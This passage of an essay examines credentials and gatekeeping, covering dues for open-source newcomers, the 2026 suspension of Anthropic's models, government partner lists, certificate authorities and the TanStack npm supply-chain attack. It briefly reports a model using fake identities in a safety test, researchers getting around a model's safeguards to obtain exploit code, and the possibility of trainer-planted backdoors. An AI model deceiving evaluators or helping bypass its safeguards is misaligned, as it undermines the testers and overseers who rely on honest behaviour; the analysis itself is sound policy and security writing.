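When a tenth of players leave each round, *q* is 1 ÷ (0.9 × 1.9), or about 0.58. A newcomer's first round is then worth −0.05 on average and a veteran's round 1.06. The average over all players is 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), or about 0.95, compared with 1 if everyone always cooperated. (This version assumes a large population and no mistakes.)

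The community as a whole loses only about 5 per cent, but the loss falls on honest newcomers. Those who stay can recover most of it, while someone who offers a single good fix and then leaves gets nothing.

Friedman and Resnick proved that with many players and a small rate of mistakes, no stable set of strategies does significantly better than dues, where newcomers give something up to veterans. Veterans have to do enough better than newcomers to make starting over unattractive, and dues are the least wasteful way to create that gap. It would be kinder to trust newcomers and have all players stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating, which would leave nobody with a reason to cheat. But in a large group somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, and a single mistake would end all cooperation.

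This makes distrust of strangers a sensible response to free names, and a maintainer who is short with new accounts isn't necessarily being unfair. But the model fits AI slop imperfectly. Dues deter only people who plan to come back, and the typical account in Raskin and colleagues' collection of slop had sent one flagged request. Dues also have to be a burden to the cheat. If an AI agent can do the required work with a tenth of the effort, the dues have to be ten times as heavy to deter its owner, and a person without an agent then has to do ten times as much work.

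### What newcomers to open source already face

Open source projects were hard for newcomers to join even before any restrictions on AI. Steinmacher, Silva and colleagues (2015) reviewed 20 studies in *A systematic literature review on the barriers faced by newcomers to open source software projects* and found 15 barriers, some technical, such as setting up the software, and others social, such as getting a reply.

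In *Why do newcomers abandon open source software projects?* (2013), Steinmacher, Wiese and colleagues studied five years of discussion at Hadoop Common, part of a system for processing large amounts of data, and found that fewer than 20 per cent of newcomers became long-term contributors. Who answered newcomers and what kind of answer they got seemed to affect whether they left, but the study found no evidence that getting no answer affected this.

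Both studies are more than ten years old, and neither measured what happens when a project stops accepting newcomers. They suggest that an automatic closing message is a poor first reply. They also suggest that most rejected newcomers would have left anyway, so a project that shuts out 100 of them may lose fewer than 20 lasting contributors.

The newer restrictions fall mostly on the same people. For example, a beginner who opened an account last week doesn't qualify for GitHub's automatic exemptions from pull request limits. In Continue's essay, someone who has contributed to open source for 20 years writes that the barrier had only ever got lower until now. The writer understands why maintainers are closing projects but expects everyone to be worse off if more of them do. The essay mentions only a couple of projects, too few to show how common closing has become.

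### Two weeks without Fable 5

People can lose access to AI models for reasons unrelated to their records. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

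The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic obviously wanted its product back, but independent experts made a similar point.

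Two days after the order, 54 security professionals published an open letter asking the government to withdraw it. The signatories included Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, and the head of the security company Sophos (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). They argued that finding insecure code is a basic function of any secure coding assistant, that rival models, including Chinese ones, could already do it, and that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous while their adversaries were advancing. They also asked for an open and scientific process for judging such risks. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not".

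The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so all users bore some of the burden of readmitting foreigners.

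Nationality is a crude credential. It excludes a security engineer at a hospital in Lyon and admits an American criminal, or a foreign one with a stolen American account. A government worried about foreign states may still prefer it, because most people who work for those states are foreign nationals. But skilled foreign spies can get an American identity more easily than the engineer in Lyon can.

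The June order affected Americans too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, American customers could keep their access under a second order, and there would then probably be less pressure to end it quickly.

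### A tester with a good record

The UK AI Security Institute had tested leading models before release for years and had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. In early September, however, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed it. Only US organisations could use the model, through verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit others.

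Anthropic didn't explain why it left out the institute. In July the institute had reported that Mythos 5 used fake identities in a cybersecurity test, but according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), Anthropic had not linked its decision to that finding.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. An official gave the White House's reasons, saying that the developers were American, that all earlier frontier models had been treated the same way, and that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request covered the models released on 22 September,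 Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

The same policy may explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, but it can't have applied to every model. Jones reports that the institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week.

Giving one country's defenders a head start makes some sense, for the same reason that AI companies let vetted defenders in first. But the institute's job is to find faults before release. If it gets a model afterwards, users may already have run into its faults. And if only one government tests a model, nobody else can catch what its testers miss. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that the US government would become the only reviewer of the most advanced models.

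The US then reversed course, as The Straits Times reported on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access and said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

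### People and machines that do not fit the form

OpenAI's Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Red Team Access accept applications only from organisations, so a security researcher who works alone has to join a firm or use a more restricted model. Yet most of curl's security reports come from people who have never sent the project anything before, so these rules may exclude some of the people who are best at finding vulnerabilities.

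Anthropic's lower tier accepts individuals, but only with photo ID. The World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset* put the number of people without official identification at about 850 million in 2021. Few of them are asking for a hacking model, but the same document checks could spread to ordinary services. Other people have documents that a checking company doesn't accept, or a name that no longer matches their passport. Someone who criticises their government under a pseudonym may have a valid passport but good reasons not to upload it.

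Small crawlers have a different problem. They can easily sign their requests, but a website's owner still has to recognise the name behind the signature, and is more likely to recognise Google than a university's new archive. Suppose the archive copies a million sites, and one in a hundred requires an application that takes ten minutes to fill in. The applications would take about 1,670 hours, most of a year's work for one person. A large search engine has the staff to do this, or can count on owners to approve it without an application because they want the visitors it sends. If the archive gets permission a year late, it can't copy the pages that have disappeared in the meantime.

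### Letting strangers in

One answer is probation, where a project can start a newcomer on a small task, such as reproducing a bug or correcting the documentation, and allow larger changes once that goes well. A mistake in a small task does little damage, and the newcomer builds a track record. But somebody has to choose the tasks and check the results, and people with jobs and children have less time for unpaid tests than students do.

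The dues model gives a reason to choose these tasks carefully. Friedman and Resnick found that starting newcomers on low stakes is less efficient than having them give veterans something useful. A newcomer who reproduces five bug reports saves the maintainers an afternoon, while a month's waiting period helps nobody. But an agent can do many of the same tasks, so the record is weaker evidence about the person than it used to be.

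Deposits work better against bulk senders. Suppose a project asks for £20 with a first pull request and returns it unless a maintainer judges the request slop. If maintainers misjudge one honest newcomer in 20, the deposit costs an honest newcomer £1 on average. Someone who sends 1,000 pieces of slop and loses 95 per cent of the deposits pays £19,000. The project needs a way to take payments and a fair judge who can't profit by keeping the money.

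But losing £20 hurts some people much more than others. Friedman and Resnick consider a non-refundable fee in a game where wealthy players feel a loss of money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. If a tenth of players leave each round, the fee has to be at least 111 to stop wealthy players from cheating and starting again, because 0.9 × 0.01 × 111 is about 1. Poor players can expect to gain only about 10 over a lifetime in the game, so they stay away. A lower fee would let them in, but then the wealthy would cheat. A refundable deposit is less of a burden, but it still excludes anyone who can't spare the money or can't pay online.

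Under sponsorship, a newcomer needs only an introduction to a maintainer, university or employer, who vouches for them and risks some reputation if things go wrong. This helps a student whose professor knows the right people much more than an equally good programmer in a town with no software companies. Sponsors who have to answer for mistakes will also tend to choose people they already know.

Appeals can correct mistaken rejections, but they take reviewers' time, and language models can write them too. In the invented example, the gate rejected 875 submissions and saved 437.5 hours of reviewing. If everyone appealed and each appeal took ten minutes, the maintainers would spend about 146 of those hours finding the 20 good submissions. Appeals also help only people who know that a gate rejected them and think it worth arguing. A first-time contributor may go elsewhere after a script closes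 their request.

### One credential per person

Friedman and Resnick proposed a more ambitious scheme that gives each person one pseudonym per community, with no replacement. A cheat can't start again under a new one, so the community can trust newcomers from the beginning without knowing their real names. The issuer has to know who has already had a pseudonym, but a blind signature prevents it from learning which one each person uses.

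The RSA example from earlier shows how this works, with *n* = 33, the issuer's private exponent 7 and its public exponent 3. Suppose Maya wants a signature on a new pseudonym whose hash is 4:

1. Maya picks a secret number, 2, and disguises the hash by multiplying it by 2³. This gives 4 × 8 = 32.
2. She sends 32 to the issuer and proves who she is. The issuer checks that she hasn't had a pseudonym for this community before.
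3. The issuer signs what it received. 32⁷ mod 33 is 32.
4. Maya divides by her secret number and gets 16, which is exactly the signature that the issuer would have put on 4.

The issuer has not seen the 4 or the 16, but it could still guess which pseudonym is Maya's if a new one appeared a minute after she applied. She should therefore wait a random time before using her pseudonym.

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues develop a similar idea for a web full of AI agents. A personhood credential proves that its holder is a person without revealing which person. An issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder appears under a different pseudonym at each website, so neither the sites nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms. A person can open an account on a forum, but not 10,000 accounts, and a ban lasts because the credential produces the same pseudonym whenever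 its holder returns to that site.

This would help newcomers with no record, because a site that can make a ban last has less reason to charge them dues. It would also help people who need anonymity. But a holder can hand the credential to an agent or rent it to a spammer, and a real person can send slop. If a site accepts credentials from five issuers, one person may be able to get five. A permanent ban is also harsh if a thief used the credential or a moderator made a mistake, so a fair scheme needs appeals and a way to replace stolen credentials.

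People without documents may still be shut out, since the issuer has to make sure nobody applies twice. It could scan irises or fingerprints instead, but some people can't provide them and others understandably refuse. It could also hold public gatherings everywhere at the same hour and give one credential to each person who turns up, because nobody can be in two places at once. That requires no passport, but it excludes people who are ill, in prison or unable to travel that day.

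A personhood credential would not have kept the engineer in Lyon online in June, because the order concerned nationality, which the credential deliberately leaves out. It also wouldn't get an independent researcher into a programme that requires proof of professional work. Small crawlers and archives could use one only through a person willing to answer for everything the machine does.

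## Who decides what counts as trusted

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department decided who could use Fable 5. Anthropic decides who gets its Red Team Access, and a few maintainers decide who may send code to Ghostty. Each has power over everyone who needs its approval, and some can profit from how they use that power.

Credential capture happens when a party that gains from granting or withholding a credential takes control of who gets it. The issuer's power grows as more relying parties require the credential. An applicant can avoid a single website that requires it, but if every website does, the issuer can raise its fee, add unrelated conditions or favour its friends.

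Existing holders also gain from keeping others out. Suppose ten certified firms test hospitals' computer systems and earn £1 million a year each. An eleventh firm would push prices down, saving each of 500 hospitals £1,000 a year, and the eleven firms would share the remaining £9.5 million. Each of the original ten would lose about £136,000 a year, so they have good reason to send experts to the issuer's meetings and ask for a harder exam, while no hospital will campaign to save £1,000.

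An issuer of certifications will tend to be too strict even if it has nothing to gain from turning firms away. It may make its exam harder in good faith, because a harder exam may keep out some bad testers. It also gets blamed when a firm it certified turns out to be crooked, but hardly anyone notices the honest firm it turned away.

### Cloudflare's list of good bots

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, decides which bots and agents go on its verified list, and sells websites the tools that admit listed traffic and challenge the rest. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, approves of signed requests but objects to one company holding all these roles. To get on the list, an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes inactive bots and restores them when their traffic returns. Nemethi describes these rules as quality control for Cloudflare's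 customers but gatekeeping for the rest of the web.

The traffic minimum is hardest on new agents, which may not be able to send enough traffic until they are on the list.

Cloudflare can reply that nobody has to use its list. Any site can check an agent's signature without Cloudflare's help, and Cloudflare's customers can write their own rules. A list that admitted everyone would be useless to them, and a traffic minimum keeps out throwaway names. An IETF working group has also adopted the protocol since Nemethi wrote, which makes it more independent. Agent Community, which published Nemethi's essay, now advertises its own "Department of Machine Verification", so Nemethi isn't a neutral critic.

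This defends the protocol well, but the list less well. Most site owners probably keep the default settings, so an unlisted agent would have to persuade them one at a time. Nemethi suggests a neutral directory that doesn't depend on any one verifier's registry. Cloudflare could still sell its tools but would no longer control the list they rely on.

### AI companies and their rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic decide who gets their less restricted models through the access tiers described earlier. Before the government became involved, they also chose the early users of their strongest models on their own, and those users often included big corporate customers, according to Quartz (2026).

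There are good reasons to let the developer choose which customers to trust. It knows what the model can do, can watch how customers use it, and takes the blame if one of them attacks somebody. It can also cut off a customer within minutes. Also, a customer whom one developer turns down can apply to another.

The AI companies that approve customers also compete with them. Anthropic sells code scans by Mythos 5, so a security firm that wants to sell similar scans has to ask a competitor for access to the model. OpenAI doesn't let approved customers build Daybreak into products they sell. This rule keeps a powerful tool away from people OpenAI hasn't checked, but it also limits competition with OpenAI's own products, and outsiders can't tell how much each of these mattered in the decision. There is no public evidence that either company has rejected a security firm to protect its own sales,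 but without approval rates, there would be little evidence even if it had happened.

Anthropic has restricted a customer for openly commercial reasons before. In June 2025, while the press was reporting that OpenAI would buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Businesses often refuse to supply their rivals, and this refusal did limited harm because Windsurf could offer other models. A refusal would be more worrying if only one model could do the job, or if the company presented a commercial decision as a safety decision.

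### The White House's trusted partners

A government doesn't usually sell a competing model, but it can have political favourites. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, gave the US government a role in choosing early users:

- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities.
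- Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
- Developers can work with the government to select those partners.

All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order does not authorise a mandatory licence. Under a standard clause, it also gives nobody a new right to sue over how the government carries it out.

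Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave access to about 20 partners approved by the government, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a CNN story on KEYT. He added that this was "not our preferred long term model", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

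On 17 July, CNBC reported that the White House was now deciding who got new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*), who described a programme called Gold Eagle, under which companies would need Washington's approval before adding partners to a launch. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said, "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

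The evidence is much better for GPT-5.6 than for the wider claim. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the preview at the government's request, whereas the account of Gold Eagle comes from anonymous sources. The request may still have worked like an order. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

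Companies that wanted to become trusted partners didn't know how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it was still unclear in August who would qualify, or whether any foreign government could qualify.

### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished its review framework by 1 August but decided not to publish it. People who had attended briefings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open-weight models.

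The secrecy favours the companies that were in the room. A lab that has read the framework can plan its tests and release dates around the review. Others may not volunteer because they know too little about it, a worry that Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes a fear among open-source developers that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. (Nolan also notes that leaving open models out could help smaller companies catch up, since they would have fewer obligations.)

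Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June reports that David Sacks, then the administration's chief AI adviser, had insisted on a voluntary scheme partly to prevent "regulatory capture" by the biggest labs. But a voluntary scheme that mainly the biggest labs understand may give them much the same advantage.

The case for government control is that intelligence agencies know things about foreign attackers that no company does, and that voters can remove a government but not an AI company's board. The government also has a reason to keep its threshold secret, because publishing it would show foreign states which hacking abilities worry the government and how well it can measure them.

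That justifies a secret test, but not secret rules about who can be a partner. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that a president could secretly give one party's national committee an advanced model before an election and deny it to the other. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, gives no evidence that either has happened, and it accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But some on the right share its main worry. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, whom Nolan quotes, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

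### What has changed since September

On 8 September, Semafor reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

There has been more progress on the companies' own safety controls. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards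 for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

None of these commitments explains how anyone becomes a trusted partner. The audits also create a new credential that could itself be captured. If each company chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient, and this kind of capture would make the credential too easy to get.

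### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon judged a supplier by its identity. Early in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) traces the dispute to contract talks. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

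The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models is a security risk. Anthropic argues that the government was punishing it for speaking out. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the rulings on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and a parallel designation. In August, a federal court in California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's security argument. The two designations rest on different laws, so the second ruling didn't simply overturn the first. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

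The government's argument has some technical support, because a model's trainer could plant a backdoor that the customer can't find. But every company that sells the Pentagon a closed model could do the same. Anthropic stood out because it had openly asked for limits, which is weak evidence of a plan to sabotage, since a saboteur would have had good reason to sign the contract without complaint.

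The Pentagon could also reduce the risk without excluding the supplier. If it kept a fixed copy of Claude on its own machines and checked the hash of the weights whenever the model started, Anthropic couldn't secretly change the model later. The check wouldn't reveal a backdoor added during training, and the Pentagon may also reasonably want a supplier that won't object in the middle of a war. But in late June the government gave federal agencies access to Mythos 5 again, so it evidently didn't think Anthropic was too dangerous for all government work.

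### How browsers choose certificate issuers

The system for web certificates is more open. Each browser comes with a list of trusted certificate issuers, and visitors see a security warning if a site's certificate comes from an issuer that isn't on the list. This gives browser makers great power over issuers, but they publish the rules for getting and staying on the list, which require regular outside audits. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, discusses applications in public before deciding, and issuers must report their own mistakes publicly.

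Browser makers also enforce the rules. In 2016, several of them stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign, which had backdated certificates and concealed its purchase of another issuer. Symantec was one of the largest issuers in the world, but Chrome phased out trust in its certificates in 2018 after Google found that Symantec had done poor checks for years. In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust because it had repeatedly broken the rules. Certificates that Entrust had already issued kept working until they expired, so websites had time to switch.

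Google also has a conflict of interest, because it runs its own certificate issuer and decides which competing issuers Chrome trusts. Public rules and discussions make it harder for Google to favour its own issuer. Having several browsers only partly limits Google's power, because a website needs a certificate that works in all the popular ones. A single large browser can therefore ruin an issuer even if all the others still trust it.

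### Testing the remedies

Published criteria help outsiders notice favouritism. The White House could publish its rules for trusted partners while keeping its hacking test classified. But a public rule can still favour insiders, as Cloudflare's traffic minimum does, so issuers should also publish how many large and small applicants they accept.

If an issuer gives reasons for a rejection, an honest applicant can correct a mistake, although too much detail would help an impostor. Appeals work only if someone independent hears them soon enough to matter. The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic began in February, according to the Center for American Progress, and the first of the two rulings came in August, by which time a start-up could have run out of money.

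Appealing against the White House list would be even harder. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory licence that Congress hadn't authorised, but would have much less to review if the government made a voluntary request. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, and possibly to give itself the power to overrule the restriction. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants to put a civilian agency in charge so that the public can question its decisions.

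Competition between issuers weakens each one's power, but every new issuer is another one that attackers can break into. Suppose each issuer wrongly rejects 20 per cent of honest applicants and has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in each year, after which the attacker can grant its credential to anyone:

| What the relying party accepts | Honest applicants left without access | Chance that an attacker can get in during the year |
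|---|---|---|
| The only issuer's credential | 20% | 1% |
| A credential from any one of five issuers | 0.03% | 4.9% |
| Credentials from any two of five issuers | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Asking for two credentials looks best, but applicants may have to apply to all five issuers. The numbers also hold only if issuers make mistakes independently. If all five demand a passport, all five will reject someone without one, and if all five use the same software, one flaw may let an attacker into all of them. Issuers that depend on fees may compete by checking less, so somebody has to remove the careless ones, as browser makers do with certificate authorities.

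A break-in at an issuer does less damage if that issuer can vouch for only some websites. The 2011 break-in at the Dutch issuer DigiNotar was so dangerous because browsers accepted its certificates for any website. In 2013, a French government issuer was responsible for unauthorised certificates for Google's domains, and Chrome then limited that issuer to French domains such as those ending in .fr. Website owners can also publish a DNS record that lists the issuers allowed to give them certificates.

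If 100 certificate issuers each have a 1 per cent chance of a break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in that year is 63 per cent. If every issuer can vouch for every website, each site faces a 63 per cent risk of an attacker getting a certificate in its name. If only one issuer can vouch for each site, the risk falls to 1 per cent, but that issuer can shut the site out. With three permitted issuers, the risk is about 3 per cent, and a site that one of them rejects can still try the other two.

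## What happens when a trusted source is compromised

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same library, and an attacker tries to slip them a malicious version. If each company inspects the code separately and has a 5 per cent chance of missing the problem, about 50 companies install it, and the other 950 can warn them. Now suppose nobody inspects the code, because all 1,000 trust the library's publisher, and the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of breaking in there. The expected number of victims is still 50, but now there is a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 install the malicious version at once, with nobody checking who could raise the alarm. The attacker also has far more reason to keep trying. (Inspection can fail in the same way if every company uses the same scanner, since a trick that gets past it once gets past it everywhere.)

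A rough formula for the harm is

harm = reach × time to detection × damage per exposure

We can estimate the harm by multiplying reach, which is the number of machines that accept the malicious item each hour, by the hours until someone notices and the cost of cleaning up each infection. If 1,000 machines an hour install the item, someone notices after two hours, and each infection costs £50 to clean up, the harm is £100,000. Trust tends to increase reach because machines accept the item automatically, and it tends to delay detection because fewer people look. The formula assumes that machines stop accepting the item as soon as someone notices, which is often too optimistic.

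### The attack on TanStack

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. TanStack's own account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, describes the attack roughly as follows (all times are UTC):

1. On 10 May the attacker copied TanStack's repository and gave the copy an unrelated name, so that it would be harder to find.
2. At 10:49 the next morning, the attacker opened a pull request that claimed to simplify some code. TanStack's normal tests waited for a maintainer's approval, which never came. But a separate workflow that measured package sizes started by itself, and it ran strangers' code with some of the project's own privileges.
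3. By 11:29 the attacker's code had put altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request and closed it, leaving nothing for a reviewer to see.
4. At 19:15 a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless fix. This started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files.
5. The tests failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. But the attacker's code was already running on the build machine. It copied the short-lived token that npm accepts under trusted publishing and uploaded the first malicious packages itself, at 19:20. A second merge set off another batch at 19:26.

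The attacker didn't need anybody's npm password. A maintainer who had read every line of both merged changes would have found nothing wrong with them.

Anyone who installed one of the packages also ran a program that searched the machine for credentials, such as cloud passwords and GitHub tokens, and sent them to the attacker. If the victim also published packages, the program tried to spread by releasing infected versions of them. A criminal group called TeamPCP made this worm and named it Mini Shai-Hulud. According to Tenable's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, the campaign compromised more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral, on npm and PyPI, the main Python registry. The day after the TanStack attack, the group published the worm's source code and offered $1,000 for the biggest attack that used it.

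### Valid provenance, but not level 3

The malicious packages had valid provenance, which correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the build service. Anyone who checked the signatures, or even that the packages came from the expected workflow, would have accepted them.

Kurmi (2026) wrote in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* that the packages carried attestations at SLSA Build Level 3, which is supposed to protect against tampering during a build. Tenable made the same claim, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* repeated it. If they were right, the standard's strongest build guarantee failed.

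The SLSA project replied that they weren't. The level depends on how well the build platform isolates its jobs, which a valid signature can't show. npm's provenance reaches only level 2, and the attack broke three rules that a level 3 platform has to enforce:

| Level 3 rule | What happened at TanStack |
|---|---|
| One build can't put false entries in a cache that another build uses | A job for a stranger's pull request filled the cache that the release job loaded |
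| A build can't reach the platform's secrets, such as its signing key | The attacker's code copied the token that let it obtain signing certificates |
| One build can't persist or affect the environment of a later one | The attacker's files were still in place nearly eight hours later |

The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the rules are public and the attack clearly broke them. However, a level 3 platform would have blocked only this route of attack. The standard doesn't cover the workflow that ran strangers' code, and such a workflow can leak other secrets without changing the release.

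GitHub has since made the attack harder to repeat. On 18 June, it released a new version of its standard tool for fetching code that blocks the most common unsafe way of fetching a stranger's pull request (GitHub, 2026). Eight days later, GitHub announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that workflows outsiders can start may no longer write to a project's main cache. The cache change probably matters more, because it protects projects that never update their workflows.

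### How people found out

TanStack had no alarm of its own and heard about the attack from outsiders. It credits Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity in the summary of its account, and a user called carlini, who posted a detailed public report at about 19:50, in the timeline. TanStack puts the delay at about 20 minutes, but by its own timeline it was nearly half an hour from the first malicious release.

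Automated scanners seem to have detected the attack sooner. Kurmi says StepSecurity's AI package analyser caught it, and Appwrite reports that a rival company, Socket, claims its AI scanner flagged every malicious TanStack version within six minutes. StepSecurity and Socket both sell scanners, so they have reason to publicise a success, but the malicious packages were easy to catch. Kurmi compared a clean version of one package with a malicious one and found that the malicious version had 23 extra files and was nearly five times as large to download.

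TanStack also admits it was lucky that the attacker's files broke the tests. If the tests had passed, the normal publishing step would have run and produced packages that looked cleaner. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) likewise reports that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer.

SLSA recommends an alert for any package that appears during a failed release run, and suggests that this could have shortened the exposure by hours. The alert would have gone off within seconds, but outsiders raised the alarm within half an hour, and much of the exposure came after that. npm doesn't let publishers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, and this applied to nearly all of the 42 packages. TanStack could only mark the malicious versions as deprecated, starting at about 21:00, and ask npm's staff to remove them,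 which took hours longer.

### Estimating the number of downloads

When TanStack published its account, it didn't know how many people had downloaded the malicious versions. A rough estimate can start from react-router, the most popular affected package. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that it had about 12.7 million downloads a week, which is about 1,260 a minute.

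Most of those downloads would have been older versions, because many projects fix the exact version of each package they use. The share that takes the newest version is unknown, so the table shows results for 1 and 10 per cent. The four-hour row is based on a guess about when npm finished removing the packages.

| Time from first malicious release | All downloads | If 1% took the newest version | If 10% did |
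|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (public report) | 38,000 | 380 | 3,800 |
| 100 minutes (deprecation begins) | 126,000 | 1,260 | 12,600 |
| 4 hours (assumed removal) | 302,000 | 3,020 | 30,200 |

The estimate assumes that downloads are spread evenly over the week. The attack came on a Monday afternoon, US time, when traffic was probably above average. But one build machine may download the same package many times a day, so the number of infected machines would be lower than the number of downloads. Adding up the downloads of all 42 packages would make the estimate worse, because a single installation often fetches several of them.

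On the table's assumptions, slow removal also mattered, because more than half of the malicious downloads came after TanStack started warning people. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), told anyone who had installed an affected version that day to assume they had been compromised. But for automated build systems it suggested auditing only installations between 19:20 and 19:30, and at least one developer installed a malicious package more than an hour after that window.

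### How the damage spread to Grafana and GitHub

Many victims probably only had to change their passwords, but a few lost nearly all their private code.

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, was running the malicious code by 19:21, about a minute after its release. No scanner could have warned the company in time. Grafana noticed the same day and replaced the credentials it believed the worm had stolen, but it missed one, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

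An attacker first used that credential on 14 May and started copying Grafana's repositories six hours later. The ransom demand followed on 15 May. Grafana's security team learned of it the next morning and confirmed the break-in that afternoon. The company refused to pay. The attacker had taken all of Grafana's repositories, including private ones with internal tools and business contacts, but the security firm Mandiant found no evidence of tampering with the code that Grafana delivers to users.

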